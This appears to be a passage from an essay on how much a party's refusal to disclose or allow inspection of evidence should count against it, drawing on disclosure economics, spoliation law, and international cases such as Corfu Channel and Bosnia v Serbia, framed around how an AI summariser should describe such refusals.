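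Bertomeu and colleagues argue that costly disclosure does not always lead to strategic silence. If disasters are common enough, silence looks so bad that firms will bear the cost of disclosing to avoid it. When they fitted their model to managers' earnings forecasts, they found that managers volunteered a substantial amount of bad news, which the classical models rule out. Their estimates also suggest that disclosure costs are high on average and vary a lot between firms. That makes a single refusal hard to interpret, since outsiders can't see how much disclosure would have cost the firm.

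A company that refuses inspection to protect a valuable secret can offer a warranty instead. Grossman shows that a full warranty can take the place of proof when a seller cannot cheaply prove quality. The factory could keep inspectors out and sign a binding promise to compensate the residents if anyone ever traces solvent to its drain. That promise would be expensive for a company that knew it was dumping. It can replace proof only if the truth can come out later, so it would be worthless for pollution that nobody could ever trace.

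### Whether people read silence as bad news

All these models assume that the audience draws the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this assumption in a simple laboratory game. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then chose an action. The experimenters also asked both players what they believed.

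Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so there was no full unravelling. How much a sender withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information. This casts doubt on Grossman's claim that customers need no experience. Someone who reads about a pollution dispute once and never learns how it ended gets no feedback.

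A small extension of the model shows how naive readers protect companies that hide evidence. Suppose every company has evidence, disclosure is free, and half the public naively scores a silent company at 50, while the other half works out the silent companies' true average. A company's reputation is the mean of the two opinions. Companies below 33 then stay silent, and their true average is 17. If only a quarter of the public is naive, the threshold drops to 20. A summariser that explained the inference to its readers could therefore get more companies to disclose, without any power to compel them.

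### When a party wants to be suspected

A weak state may gain a great deal if its enemies think it has terrible weapons, whereas a factory gains nothing if people think it dumps solvent. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a big power facing a small one that may secretly have tried to arm itself. In the model, inspectors never make mistakes and cost almost nothing, so neither error nor expense can explain a refusal.

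The big power's leader may be a dove who never wants to attack an unarmed state, a hawk who attacks whether or not he thinks the small state is armed, or an opportunist who attacks only if it is probably unarmed. The small state's leader is probably normal but may be "crazy", meaning more likely to do something like share weapons with terrorists. An unarmed state refuses inspection because the opportunist would attack if he knew the truth. An armed state may also refuse, because the big power might take a display of weapons as a sign that the leader is crazy and attack. Since revealing the evidence can provoke an attack in either case, unravelling never starts.

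The model has an equilibrium (a set of strategies that nobody gains by abandoning alone) in which the small state always refuses, so the refusal reveals nothing. In another equilibrium, it lets inspectors in if it is armed and refuses if it is not, so a refusal proves that it has no weapons, the opposite of what most commentators would conclude. The result depends on how much the big power fears a crazy leader with weapons. If that fear were small enough, armed states would show their weapons to deter an attack, and the outcome would again be Grossman's full disclosure.

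Baliga and Sjöström cite Saddam Hussein, who appears to have deliberately left it unclear whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, both when it had them and when it no longer did. They also cite Israel's policy of neither confirming nor denying that it has nuclear weapons, which may deter enemies without inviting sanctions.

Pressing for inspections can also make things worse in this model. In the cases that interest Baliga and Sjöström most, a small state that cannot hide its weakness always tries to arm, whereas one that can keep others unsure of its strength may not. If weapons are so expensive that a normal leader wouldn't seek them anyway, the ordinary argument for inspections holds.

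A summariser should ask whether a party benefits from suspicion before treating its refusal to allow verification as an admission. A company rumoured to have a secret new product might benefit from the rumour, but a company accused of poisoning a river almost certainly would not.

### How parties would adapt to a known rule

A company cares more about a summariser with hundreds of millions of users than about one sceptical reader. It can also learn the summariser's rule in advance, since its press office can ask the model how it would describe a refusal. The table uses the same 120 companies as before, 30 of which have nothing to show, and assumes that the public adopts whatever score the summariser gives to silence.

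| Score given to a silent company | Companies that stay silent | Their real average |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (ignores the refusal) | 75 | 35 |
| 33 (infers correctly) | 60 | 33 |
| 0 (assumes the worst) | 30 | 50 |

The correct rule gets 15 more companies to disclose than ignoring the refusal does. The harshest rule gets the most disclosure but is the least accurate. Once every company with evidence has shown it, the only silent companies are those with none to show. These companies are average, but the summariser gives them the worst possible score.

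Companies could also respond by staging a partial inspection, without becoming much more open. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's data, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman shows the most favourable items, so the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. Suppose the site has ten sampling spots whose scores vary independently and evenly from 0 to 100, and the company shows its best three, which score 90, 80 and 70. A reader who takes them as typical will score the site at 80. But the other seven must lie between 0 and 70, so they average about 35, which brings the site's average to about 49. If the scientists had chosen the three spots at random and got the same results, the estimate for the site would be 59. A summary that reports "an inspection found little solvent" should therefore include who chose where to dig.

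Claiming inability is even easier. If the summariser accepts every such claim and scores the claimant as average, each company with a score below 50 will claim that a landlord, a regulation or an insurer forbids access. Those 45 companies will be grouped with the 30 that have a real excuse, which is the same result as ignoring refusals altogether. Rejecting every claim would be unfair to the 30. The summariser has to look for evidence that outsiders can check, such as the text of the regulation, whether the obstacle existed before the accusation, and whether the company tried to get around it.

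Accusers can adapt too. If every refusal counts against a company, a competitor or campaign group can damage it by demanding an inspection that no sensible company would accept, such as one with unannounced access at any hour, copies of every customer contract, and the right to film. If 90% of clean companies would refuse those terms, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1.11, and a refusal can raise a 30% suspicion to 32% at most. Yet a headline that the company "refused an independent inspection" would be just as true as if it had refused a university team's request for a few soil samples.

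## When national courts hold missing evidence against a party

Courts set conditions for the inference to try to distinguish a damning refusal from a sensible one. An early version of one condition appears in *Armory v. Delamirie*, the 1722 jewel case that Breyer used to illustrate punishment. e-Discovery Team's *The Chimney Sweep Boy and the Goldsmith* reprints the few lines of the original report after a partly invented account of the trial. When the young chimney sweep brought in his jewel, the goldsmith's apprentice pretended to weigh it, took out the stones, and called to his master that it came to three halfpence. The master offered the boy that sum, but the boy refused and demanded his jewel. The apprentice handed back the empty socket.

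The missing stones affected only the amount of damages. The court held the goldsmith liable on two separate rules, that a finder may keep a jewel against anyone but its true owner and that a master answers for his apprentice. Several people in the trade testified what a jewel "of the finest water", meaning the best quality, would be worth if it fitted the socket. The Chief Justice told the jurors to award that amount unless the goldsmith produced the jewel and showed that it was worse. The size of the socket therefore limited how much the jurors could presume.

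In a Missouri case of 1882, the judges had trouble setting an award because no physical evidence indicated the amount. Maguire and Vincent (1935) retell the case in *Admissions Implied from Spoliation or Related Conduct*. A partner in a dry-goods business had secretly traded in whisky with the firm's money, and he burned the account-book pages that recorded the profits. A bare majority of the judges accepted the other partner's figure of $200,000. When somebody pointed out that this figure included profits from other goods, whose records nobody had burned, the judges cut the whisky award to $100,000 less an adjustment. Witnesses had testified that they understood from the defendant himself that the whisky would bring in about that much. Maguire and Vincent remark that a lawyer could well argue that the final award rested on the defendant's own words and not on the burned pages.

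In a New York case, a seller said that fraud had led him to sell shares for a tenth of their value. Some of the defendants withheld evidence, but only about the shares' value. The trial judge threw out their whole defence, but the appeal court barred them only from disputing the value. They could still argue that the seller had settled the claim and signed a release.

Similarly, even if the factory's refusal makes dumping more likely, it does very little to support a claim that the company dumped 40,000 litres.

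### The conditions

American courts spell out the conditions in the most detail, because the judge has to decide whether to tell jurors that they may draw the inference. The appeals judge Cabranes (2002), in *Residential Funding Corporation v. DeGeorge Financial Corp*, set out most of the list below. *Rule 37(e)*, an article in the law journal *Judicature*, adds that before 2015 every federal appeals circuit also required prejudice. The party that wants the inference has to show:

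- Control: the other side had the evidence in its power.
- Duty: the other side had an obligation to preserve the evidence or hand it over.
- Relevance: a reasonable jury could find that the missing evidence would have supported the claim.
- A culpable state of mind: the other side was at fault, somewhere on a scale from carelessness to deliberate destruction.
- Prejudice: the loss actually harmed the party that wants the inference.

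*Linking the Culpability and Circumstantial Evidence Requirements for the Spoliation Inference* (Dropkin, 2002) describes three ways a duty to preserve evidence can arise. A law or professional code may impose it, a business may take it on by adopting a formal policy on keeping documents, or a lawsuit may be under way, threatened or reasonably foreseeable. The duty covers only what is reasonable. When a utility pole fell on a passing car in New York State, an emergency crew sawed it up to clear the road, and an appeal court did not expect the utility to have saved it for a lawsuit. Dropkin contrasts this with the case of a widow who sued a boat's manufacturer after an explosion killed her husband. Her own expert used a chain saw and a sledgehammer on the boat and destroyed the area his theory depended on. The judge told the jurors they could assume the lost evidence would have hurt her case,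 and they found for the manufacturer.

This condition combines notice with legal obligation, and a summariser should keep the two apart. On notice, Breyer wrote that the inference depends on the party having known that the documents were relevant. That makes evidential sense, since people have little reason to hide documents they think are worthless. Legal obligation matters mainly for deciding whether punishment would be fair. The factory may have no obligation to let a university laboratory onto its land. Its refusal would still be some evidence, but innocent refusals are more common in such cases, because people often decline to do things they don't have to do.

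Relevance is also hard to show, because the party that wants the inference must say something about the contents of evidence it has never seen. Maguire and Vincent ask what anyone could infer from the bare fact that a defendant "destroyed an account book", since it might have held his household accounts. Dropkin found that some courts require only proof of which item is missing, while others also require evidence of what it contained. Cabranes sought a middle course, in which the party must offer enough for a jury to infer that the evidence was of the kind alleged, but courts must not demand so much that people benefit from destroying evidence.

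### Whether carelessness is enough

American courts have argued longest over what state of mind the party that failed to produce the evidence must have had. In the case that Cabranes decided, Residential Funding, a company, and DeGeorge, a group of companies, were suing each other for breach of contract. DeGeorge wanted Residential Funding's emails, especially those from the last three months of 1998. Residential Funding hired a specialist firm to recover them from backup tapes, missed several deadlines, and produced none from those months. DeGeorge received the tapes three days before the trial, and Residential Funding at first refused to answer technical questions about them. Within four days, DeGeorge's own specialists found 950,000 emails on the tapes for November and December.

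The trial judge saw some "purposeful sluggishness" in this but no bad faith or gross negligence, so she refused to instruct the jury about the missing emails. The jury awarded Residential Funding $96.4 million. The appeals court sent the question back to her because ordinary negligence can be enough to justify such an instruction. Cabranes reasoned that each party should bear the risk of its own negligence, and quoted an earlier judge's view that it makes little difference to the victim whether the loss was deliberate. English judges have similarly cited *Armory v Delamirie* in suits against solicitors who negligently let a client's claim lapse.

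This argument is about who should bear a loss, and it doesn't settle what the emails contained. The parties printed 4,000 of the 950,000 emails before the trial ended, and 30 of those fell within DeGeorge's request. None of the 30 appeared to damage Residential Funding. The 4,000 were less than half of one percent of the total, so the rest could have been more damaging, but the sluggishness had looked more suspicious than anything in the printed emails.

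Maguire and Vincent had explained in 1935 why carelessly destroying a document is poor evidence that it was damaging. A party that destroys a document probably thought it would hurt them, and since they had read it, they were probably right. But if they destroyed it out of "happy-go-lucky carelessness", they need not have had any belief about it, so the inference fails. Maguire and Vincent's example was a dispute over refunds of railway freight charges. The railways had cleared out old station records in the normal course of business, and one carrier testified that keeping them would have taken more than 11 miles of shelving. A court official found negligence and applied the presumption anyway. The judge overruled him and held that the presumption required fraud, stressing that the shippers had originally received adequate paperwork of their own.

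In 2015 the federal rule-makers adopted this view for electronic records. In their note on the amended Rule 37(e), they rejected *Residential Funding* by name. The amended text, which the e-Discovery Team reproduces, has two levels. If the loss of electronic information has harmed the other side, a judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice." The judge may presume that the information was unfavourable, tell jurors that they may or must presume so, or decide the whole case on that ground only after a finding that the party acted with "intent to deprive" its opponent of the information. Nobody then has to prove prejudice separately.

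Intent to deprive means wanting to keep the evidence from another party. A manager who wipes a server to save money, knowing that a lawsuit is coming, destroys the files knowingly but perhaps without that intent. In the case of the missing taser video, the Second Circuit held that neither negligence nor knowing destruction is enough for these sanctions, though a party can prove intent on the ordinary balance of probabilities. The rule can therefore exclude an inference that the evidence would support. The man who discarded the collapsed shop chain's cheques had acted "in knowing disregard" of the money-order company's claim, and Breyer thought this made the discarding at least weak evidence. But the trial judge found no bad faith, so if the cheques had been electronic files, the inference would probably fail today.

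The amendment doesn't cover paper or physical objects. Mealey's *Panel Tosses CERCLA, State Claims, Says Sanctions Valid* (2025) reports that an appeals court upheld sanctions against a metal-processing company that had destroyed more than 23,000 pounds of documents, in a dispute over the cost of cleaning up a contaminated site. A U.S. District Court then quoted that decision's negligence standard in a case where the defendants had been destroying handwritten records of cannabis sales every day.

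State courts also make their own rules. The Commercial Division Blog's *Adverse Inference Charge Appropriate Even Where Evidence Negligently Destroyed* (2015) reports that, two weeks after the federal amendment took effect, New York's highest court confirmed that negligent destruction of evidence can be enough for an adverse inference. In a more recent New York case, described in New York Appellate Digest's *The Incident in Which Plaintiff Was Injured by Broken Glass* (2026), the injured plaintiff alleged that a glass door broke when he or she pulled on it. An employee of the building's security company, who had seen video of the incident before it was negligently erased, said that the plaintiff had punched the door. The appeal court thought it too severe to exclude the employee's testimony, but it held that the plaintiff was entitled to an adverse inference instruction.

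So in New York, the treatment of a carelessly erased video can depend on whether the lawsuit is in state or federal court. A summariser that finds "the court drew an adverse inference" in an old news story should check whether the court found intent. If the court found only carelessness, the inference is hardly evidence of what was on the video.

### Strengthening a case and filling a gap in it

Even when a party meets all the conditions, judges disagree about how much the inference can prove. Maguire and Vincent quote the English lawyer W. D. Evans, who wrote in 1806 that a refusal cannot "supply the total deficiency of proof" and can only make suspicious evidence more believable or a feeble inference stronger. Wigmore, who wrote the leading American treatise on evidence, went further in a passage that Breyer quotes. He wrote that the failure to produce a document can be enough by itself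 to infer that its contents were unfavourable, provided the opponent first shows which document is missing.

Breyer did not have to choose between them, because the money-order company had other evidence, although most of it was circumstantial. It had proved the dates and amounts of the sales, and had shown that the combined balance of the Massachusetts accounts stayed near or above what the shops had taken for the money orders. It could trace only one sum, $1,204.85, all the way from a shop in New Hampshire to the men winding up the chain, but the trial judge found that this transfer was typical. The inference from the discarded records filled the remaining gap, which Breyer thought the judge could reasonably treat as fairly small.

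Australian law takes its rule from *Jones v Dunkel*, a 1959 decision of the High Court of Australia. Two trucks had collided, one of the drivers had died, and his widow sued. The defence did not call the surviving driver, who could have explained what happened. The majority ordered a new trial because the judge had not properly told the jury how to treat his absence. Jurors could infer more confidently that he was at fault because he had not testified, but only if the physical evidence already gave some ground for that inference. Two judges dissented because they thought the physical evidence was too weak to support any conclusion.

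The Australian rule has a sharp cutoff that probability theory lacks, since in probability theory a refusal multiplies whatever odds are already there. But the two usually agree in practice, because if there is no other reason to suspect the factory, the odds start near zero and stay near zero after a refusal.

The UK Supreme Court kept legal rules on adverse inferences to a minimum in *Royal Mail Group Ltd v Efobi* (2021). Efobi, a postman with qualifications in computing, alleged race discrimination after Royal Mail repeatedly rejected him for technical jobs. Royal Mail did not call the people who had turned him down as witnesses. Lord Leggatt wrote that tribunals should be free to draw or refuse inferences by common sense, "without the need to consult law books". The factors he suggested considering included whether the witness was available, what they could be expected to know, what other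 evidence addressed the same point, and how much the point mattered. Efobi lost. Even if the tribunal had inferred that those people knew his race, that would not have shown that they rejected him because of it.

This approach suits a summariser better than a checklist of elements because it allows for degrees. But two sensible people can apply it to the same silence and disagree, with no rule for deciding which of them is wrong.

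### Silence and privilege

In American criminal trials, neither the prosecutor nor the judge may invite jurors to treat the defendant's failure to testify as evidence of guilt. In *Griffin v. California* (1965), a murder case, the prosecutor reminded the jury that the defendant had not testified, and the judge told jurors that they could hold this against him where he would have known the facts. The US Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It accepted that jurors might draw the inference on their own, but it objected when a court "solemnizes the silence of the accused into evidence against him" (quoted in Livermore).

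The same court allowed the inference in *Baxter v. Palmigiano* (1976). Rhode Island prison officials had accused an inmate of inciting a disturbance and told him that he could stay silent but that his silence would count against him. The justices held that this was constitutional because the hearing was not a criminal trial. They added that the Constitution does not forbid such inferences in civil cases when a party refuses to answer probative evidence. The prison's rules did not let officials punish the inmate for silence alone, so his silence could only add to other evidence.

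Silence is as informative in a criminal case as in a civil one, but mistakes are more serious and the right to stay silent carries more weight, though how much more varies by country. In England and Wales, a 1994 law lets jurors in criminal trials draw inferences from a defendant's silence in some circumstances, but they cannot convict on silence alone. Defendants may also have innocent reasons for staying silent. Maguire and Vincent note that many American defendants did not testify because the prosecution could then have brought up their old convictions.

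The same thinking explains how courts treat privilege, a legal right to withhold certain evidence, such as what a client told a lawyer or, in some cases, what one spouse could say about the other. Most American courts forbid any adverse inference when someone claims a privilege, even though, as Livermore points out, this is the one situation in which a party truly controls a witness. He explains the rule by his theory that the inference is really a way to make people produce evidence. Society has decided that they need not produce privileged evidence, so punishing them for withholding it would make no sense. But a defendant who keeps his wife from testifying may not then hint that the prosecution had sinister reasons for not calling her.

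A privilege claim is also weak evidence of what the advice said, because lawyers claim privilege routinely, whether or not the advice was embarrassing. A summariser should therefore give no weight to a company's refusal to publish its lawyers' letters. But privilege does not cover the soil under a drain. Saying that it refused sampling "on legal advice" explains where the company's decision came from but does not make the refusal privileged.

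### The critics and some replies

Wigmore defended the inference from a missing witness by appealing to human nature. An "honest and therefore fearless claimant" would naturally bring the evidence, so someone who doesn't is probably afraid of it. Livermore thinks this reads far too much into a lawyer's choices, which can have innocent motives. He also considers the rule perverse in practice. Courts usually treat a party's friends, relatives and employees as being in its control, so the rule pushes each side to call the witnesses whom jurors have most reason to think biased.

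He reprints an appeals court's refutation of one such argument, which the judges called "gamesmanship." A defence lawyer wanted to tell the jury that the prosecution's failure to call a man named Spalding was suspicious, although she had interviewed Spalding herself. The court reasoned that if his evidence would have hurt her client, her argument was a fraud; if it would have helped, she could have called him; and if it would have done neither, his absence meant nothing.

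That argument works because both sides could reach the witness. Maguire and Vincent made a more general version of it in 1935, suggesting that since parties can now compel each other to hand over evidence, it may be wise to underrate inferences from suppression and make parties get the evidence itself. But they also recognized that no court order can recover a burned paper or a murdered witness. The public is in much the same position, because residents, newspapers and chatbot users can't subpoena the factory's soil unless they sue. This objection to the inference therefore loses most of its force outside a courtroom.

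Many of the innocent reasons on Livermore's list also apply only to people. A truthful witness may be forgetful or make a bad impression, but these problems don't arise with a soil sample. Maguire and Vincent noticed a similar difference between documents and witnesses, since someone who keeps a witness away may be trying to prevent a lie. They did not think this difference should matter in court, where "truth" is whatever the jury finds after hearing everything, but it should matter for a summariser used to find out what happened at the factory. A company that refuses a physical test has fewer possible innocent reasons than a lawyer who doesn't call a witness, although it may still be protecting trade secrets or distrust the scientists.

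Livermore would keep the inference only where certain evidence ought always to appear. In one of his examples, a company sued a railway for contaminating its bauxite in dirty wagons. The railway showed that it routinely cleaned its wagons and recorded each cleaning, but it did not produce the records for the wagons in question. Livermore thinks a court may reasonably insist on such records because the threat of an adverse inference will lead parties to produce them. The example also supports an ordinary inference, because a railway with records showing that it had cleaned those wagons would almost certainly have produced them.

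Livermore's example of a bad inference is an Arizona killing. The police let a family friend wipe a pair of scissors that lay beside the body. The accused later said the dead man had attacked him with them, and the state's highest court held that jurors should be told they could infer that the lost evidence would have been against the state's interests. But the police had not yet heard the self-defence story when they let the friend clean up, so they could not have been hiding evidence for it. Livermore calls the inference charitable speculation, and it is hard to disagree on the facts he gives.

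The remaining objection is that evidence of obstruction could inflame jurors until they condemned a party on general principles. Maguire and Vincent feared this, and noted that judges were not immune either, as the whisky case showed. *Spoliation of Evidence* (2005) quotes a New York federal court's remark that an adverse inference instruction "often ends litigation" because the party that lost the evidence cannot overcome the instruction. This is a judge's impression, and measuring the effect would require mock trials that differed only in whether jurors received the instruction and in how much the missing evidence really proved. If the impression is right, jurors treat a modest piece of evidence as nearly conclusive, and a summariser's readers might do the same with a prominent sentence about a refusal.

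### What outsiders can check

A court applies its conditions after both sides have produced documents and answered questions under oath. A summariser has only what is public. For the factory, the division would look roughly like this:

| Condition | What public sources may show | What usually needs a hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Who owns and runs the site | Who really made the decision to refuse |
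| Duty and notice | Laws on keeping records or allowing inspections; the date of the first complaint | Who in the company knew of the complaint, and when |
| Relevance | Whether the plant uses solvent, and whether the proposed test would detect it | What a lost or secret document contained |
| State of mind | The company's stated reason, its past policy, and the timing of any change | Whether the stated reason was the real one |
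| Prejudice | Whether similar evidence exists elsewhere, such as samples from the river | How much the missing evidence would have changed the result |

Control and notice are the easiest to establish, and checking them rules out many bad inferences. If a company shredded its old records in March and the first complaint came in June, a court can infer little from the shredding unless someone shows that the company expected the complaint.

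State of mind is by far the hardest to establish. Most of what made Residential Funding look evasive, including the date it hired the specialist firm and its refusal to answer simple questions about the tapes, came from sworn statements and emails between the lawyers. An outsider in the summer of 2001 could have learned only that the company was working on the emails and had run into technical problems. In the factory example, a summariser can usually establish that the company "refused" an inspection, and sometimes that it gave a reason that doesn't fit its earlier conduct. "Concealed" and "covered up" are claims about what its managers knew and wanted, so a summariser should not use them until a court or an investigation has found evidence of that.

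## When the party withholding evidence is a state

A state can withhold far more evidence than a private company can, but its refusal is often weaker evidence against it. A court may eventually order a company to let inspectors into its factory, while often nobody can give a government such an order. The government runs the police and the archives, and decides which foreigners may enter the country. It can also plead national security, which may be a genuine reason whether or not the evidence is damaging, so even governments with nothing to hide are more likely to refuse. If 80% of governments with nothing to hide on some point would still refuse to release the minutes of their defence council, a refusal can multiply the odds that the accusation is true by 1.25 at most.

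The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, has been cautious about inferring anything from a state's refusal to provide evidence, while international human rights courts, which mostly hear complaints by individuals against states, have been much more willing to do so.

### Both sides of the Corfu Channel case

On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. The explosions killed 44 sailors and injured 42. Three weeks later, British minesweepers found 22 recently laid mines there. The International Court of Justice's *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949) decided whether Albania was responsible.

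Britain alleged that Albania had laid the mines, but hardly tried to prove it, since Albania had no navy. It also alleged that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's help or consent, and called a former Yugoslav officer who said he had seen the ships take mines on board. The judges did not think this proved collusion, because "a charge of such exceptional gravity" required more certainty. Britain's remaining claim was that Albania must at least have known about the mines.

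Albania controlled the coast, so Britain could hardly look for witnesses or logbooks there. The judges held that a state that cannot get direct proof for this reason may be allowed "more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", provided that the inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt. They also held that Albania's control of the coast did not prove that it knew, and did not by itself shift the burden of proof.

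There was plenty of circumstantial evidence. Albania had been watching the channel closely. It had fired towards British cruisers in May 1946, and its lookouts had orders to report every movement. After the British sweep, it protested to the United Nations about the minesweepers but not about whoever had mined its waters. It opened no inquiry into the explosions, whereas Greece immediately appointed a commission.

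The judges also sent naval experts to the Albanian coast. On a moonless night in January 1949, a blacked-out motor ship sailed past a lookout post, and the experts heard its engine from 1,800 metres away. They estimated that laying the mines would have taken at least two hours, and part of the route lay within about 500 metres of the shore. The judges held Albania responsible by eleven votes to five.

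Albania had let those experts in, so some of the best evidence against it came from a check it allowed. The case supports drawing inferences from control and conduct, but it is little help in deciding what to infer when a state refuses access.

Judge Zoričić, who dissented, called the evidence "suspicions, conjectures and presumptions". He pointed out that the experts had assumed normal weather and a normal lookout, and that nobody knew the date of the minelaying. He also thought that a new government without diplomatic experience might react oddly to events. His point about the weather has some force, but inexperience doesn't easily explain why a government would complain about minesweepers and not about mines. A law-journal editorial, *Corfu Channel Case*, remarked that the relaxed rules of evidence seemed in practice to have shifted the burden of proof, although the judges had said that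 control alone would not shift it.

Albania in turn accused Britain of sending the warships to intimidate it and spy on its defences. The day after the explosions, the commander of one destroyer wrote a report about the "opportunities to study Albanian defences at close range", and in it he mentioned naval orders called XCU. The judges formally asked for these orders. Britain refused, citing naval secrecy, and its witnesses would not answer questions about them.

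The judges said they could not draw any conclusion from this refusal that differed from what the events suggested. The ships had sailed in line with their guns in the normal position, and had not fired even after two of them hit mines. The judges held by fourteen votes to two that the passage had not violated Albania's sovereignty.

The judges' decision to give Britain's refusal no weight is defensible, but it would have been reasonable to give it a little. Navies routinely keep their orders secret, so the refusal proved little, and the ships' behaviour was much more direct evidence of whether they had threatened anyone. But their behaviour couldn't show whether the captains had orders to observe the coast, and on that point the judges relied largely on what the British agent and the destroyer's commander told them. Britain could have offered an extract, or let the judges read the orders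 in private.

Britain also argued that it had to sweep the channel without Albania's consent to secure the mines as evidence before anyone removed them. The judges unanimously rejected this. They wrote that only the most powerful states could use such a right, and that it could easily pervert international justice. They accepted Albania's "complete failure" to carry out its duties after the explosions only as an extenuating circumstance for Britain. If a state cannot lawfully seize evidence on another's territory, inference may be its only remedy.

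### The redacted minutes in Bosnia v Serbia

The same court heard a more serious charge when Bosnia accused Serbia of genocide during the war of the 1990s. Bosnia had to show that the killers intended to destroy the Bosnian Muslims as a group, at least in part, and that Serbia was responsible for what they did. The minutes of the Supreme Defence Council, the body that directed the Yugoslav army, might have helped Bosnia prove both. The UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had obtained the minutes, but Bosnia had only a version with passages blacked out.

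Bosnia asked the judges to order Serbia to produce complete copies, but they declined. According to IWPR's *Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling?*, Bosnia's lawyer Sakib Softić said the judges replied that they already had enough evidence. In the judgment, they wrote that they had "not failed to note" Bosnia's suggestion that they might draw their own conclusions from the missing passages, but they drew none.

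In *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2007), the International Court of Justice found that Serbia had violated its duties to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica and to cooperate fully with the war crimes tribunal, but had neither committed genocide nor been an accomplice to it. In the full judgment, the International Court of Justice (2007) applied a standard of proof suited to "charges of exceptional gravity", similar to the one it had applied to the alleged collusion in the Corfu Channel.

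The court's vice-president, Al-Khasawneh (2007), wrote in *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Al-Khasawneh* that the minutes could reasonably be expected to shed light on both central questions. The majority had pointed out that Bosnia already had extensive documentation, and he thought this reasoning was worse than the court's failure to act. He was right to be suspicious of it, since extensive documentation can replace the missing documents only if it covers the same point.

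Article 49 of the court's statute lets the judges call for documents and requires them to take formal note of any refusal. Al-Khasawneh complained that the majority had noted Bosnia's suggestion but not Serbia's refusal. He thought they should have either shifted the burden of proof or allowed inferences more freely, and he quoted the Corfu Channel passage in support. That passage clearly supports freer inference, but it gives weaker support for shifting the burden. The majority could also have answered that Serbia had never refused a formal order, but this is a poor excuse, because the judges themselves had decided not to make one.

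Outsiders usually have to guess why a state withholds a document, but in this case there is some testimony. In a press report reprinted in memoria.cat's *Srebrenica, la vergonya d'Europa*, lawyers described Belgrade's negotiations with the war crimes tribunal over the minutes. They said Serbia's representatives were open about wanting passages removed to protect its case at the International Court of Justice, even while they argued for secrecy on grounds of national security. If the lawyers are right, the refusal is much stronger evidence than a routine claim of secrecy would be.

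It still doesn't show which part of the case Belgrade was worried about. Balkan Witness, a website that collects articles about the Yugoslav wars, summarises a 2007 report that extracts published in Montenegro suggest the ruling may have been wrong. According to its summary of another article, the redacted documents confirm that Belgrade controlled and funded the Bosnian Serb army. Evidence of control would help show that Serbia was responsible for the army's actions, but a record of payments and supplies wouldn't by itself prove intent to destroy a people. The outcome also didn't depend only on the minutes. Al-Khasawneh disagreed with the majority about the legal test for control and about whether a pattern of mass killing proves genocidal intent.

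### When only the state knows what happened

Human rights courts often hear from families who have no documents. Manfredo Velásquez, a Honduran student, disappeared in 1981. In his case, *Velásquez Rodríguez v. Honduras* (1988), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that a state cannot defend itself by citing a lack of proof that nobody could obtain without its cooperation. Forced disappearance is designed to leave no evidence, so strictly requiring direct proof would reward the states that concealed it best.

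The judges still required evidence. They found that Honduran officials had carried out or tolerated a practice of disappearances between 1981 and 1984, and that the student's case fitted it. In a companion case about two Costa Ricans who vanished while travelling, the court again found this practice but held Honduras not responsible, because the evidence conflicted on whether the couple had left the country. Honduras had investigated that case badly too, but the judges did not accept this as a substitute for evidence connecting the couple's disappearance to the practice.

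The European Court of Human Rights took a similar approach in *Timurtaş v. Turkey* (2000). A father whose son had disappeared produced a photocopy of what looked like a military report recording the son's capture. Turkey said the copy was not authentic and that the real document with that reference number was secret. The judges noted that Turkey could have let investigators compare the two documents without reading the secret one. Because it had not, they inferred that the photocopy was genuine. This inference was about as well founded as an adverse inference can be, because the check would have been easy, disclosed almost nothing, and settled the point.

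Two later judgments put more of the burden on the state. Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen, said that Macedonian agents had held him in a Skopje hotel for 23 days and then handed him to the CIA, which flew him to Afghanistan. Flight records and a statement by a former Macedonian interior minister supported his account. In *El-Masri v. Macedonia* (2012), the judges decided that this evidence was enough to require an explanation from the government, and that the government had not given a convincing one.

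*Carter v. Russia* (2021) concerned Alexander Litvinenko, a Russian defector who died of polonium poisoning in London. Once there was strong evidence that two men had killed him on behalf of the Russian state, the judges expected Russia to show that the men had acted on their own, since Russia would have been best placed to prove it if they had. The judges drew adverse inferences from Russia's refusal to hand over its investigation file.

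#### Monitors kept out of eastern Ukraine

In *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights extended this reasoning from documents to inspections. Ukraine accused Russia of killings, torture and unlawful detention in areas that separatists under Russian control had held since 2014. Monitors from the United Nations and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe worked in the region, but the separatists turned them back at checkpoints and kept them out of places of detention, often citing Covid quarantine in 2020.

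The judges distinguished these restrictions from those caused by fighting and unexploded mines. They likened keeping monitors out to withholding crucial documents, since in both situations the state alone knows most of the facts. They concluded that they could draw inferences from the repeated restrictions. In 2017, the UN human rights office had made the same point more cautiously, writing that the denial of access "raises serious concerns that human rights abuses may be occurring."

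The standard for the alleged violations themselves was proof beyond reasonable doubt, and most of that proof came from elsewhere. Prisoners gave their accounts after being released in exchanges in 2017 and 2019. Documents and testimony about executions emerged when Ukrainian forces regained Sloviansk in 2014. People found mass graves and bodies with signs of torture after Ukrainian forces regained Bucha in 2022.

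Because access was blocked, the record was patchy and many accounts emerged years late. In 2016, the UN office found that most newly documented cases of torture and disappearance dated from earlier periods. It attributed this to the hidden nature of the abuse and to delayed reporting, "rather than a genuine improvement" in behaviour. A summariser that counted reports by year could easily conclude that no torture occurred in a year when access was blocked.

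The judges also ruled that a state citing national security needs "reasonable and solid grounds" for secrecy, and even then must consider blacking out the sensitive passages or supplying a summary. The court had applied this rule earlier to Russian files on the Katyn massacre. In the Ukrainian case, it said Russia had used national security "with a broad brush" and had not tried to find a safe way to share the information. When the judges wanted to know whether the separatist commander Igor Girkin had worked for the Russian security service, Russia only cited press reports that he had retired.

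Such alternatives make a refusal more informative, as the offer of confidentiality did in the factory example, because few innocent governments would keep even a summary from judges.

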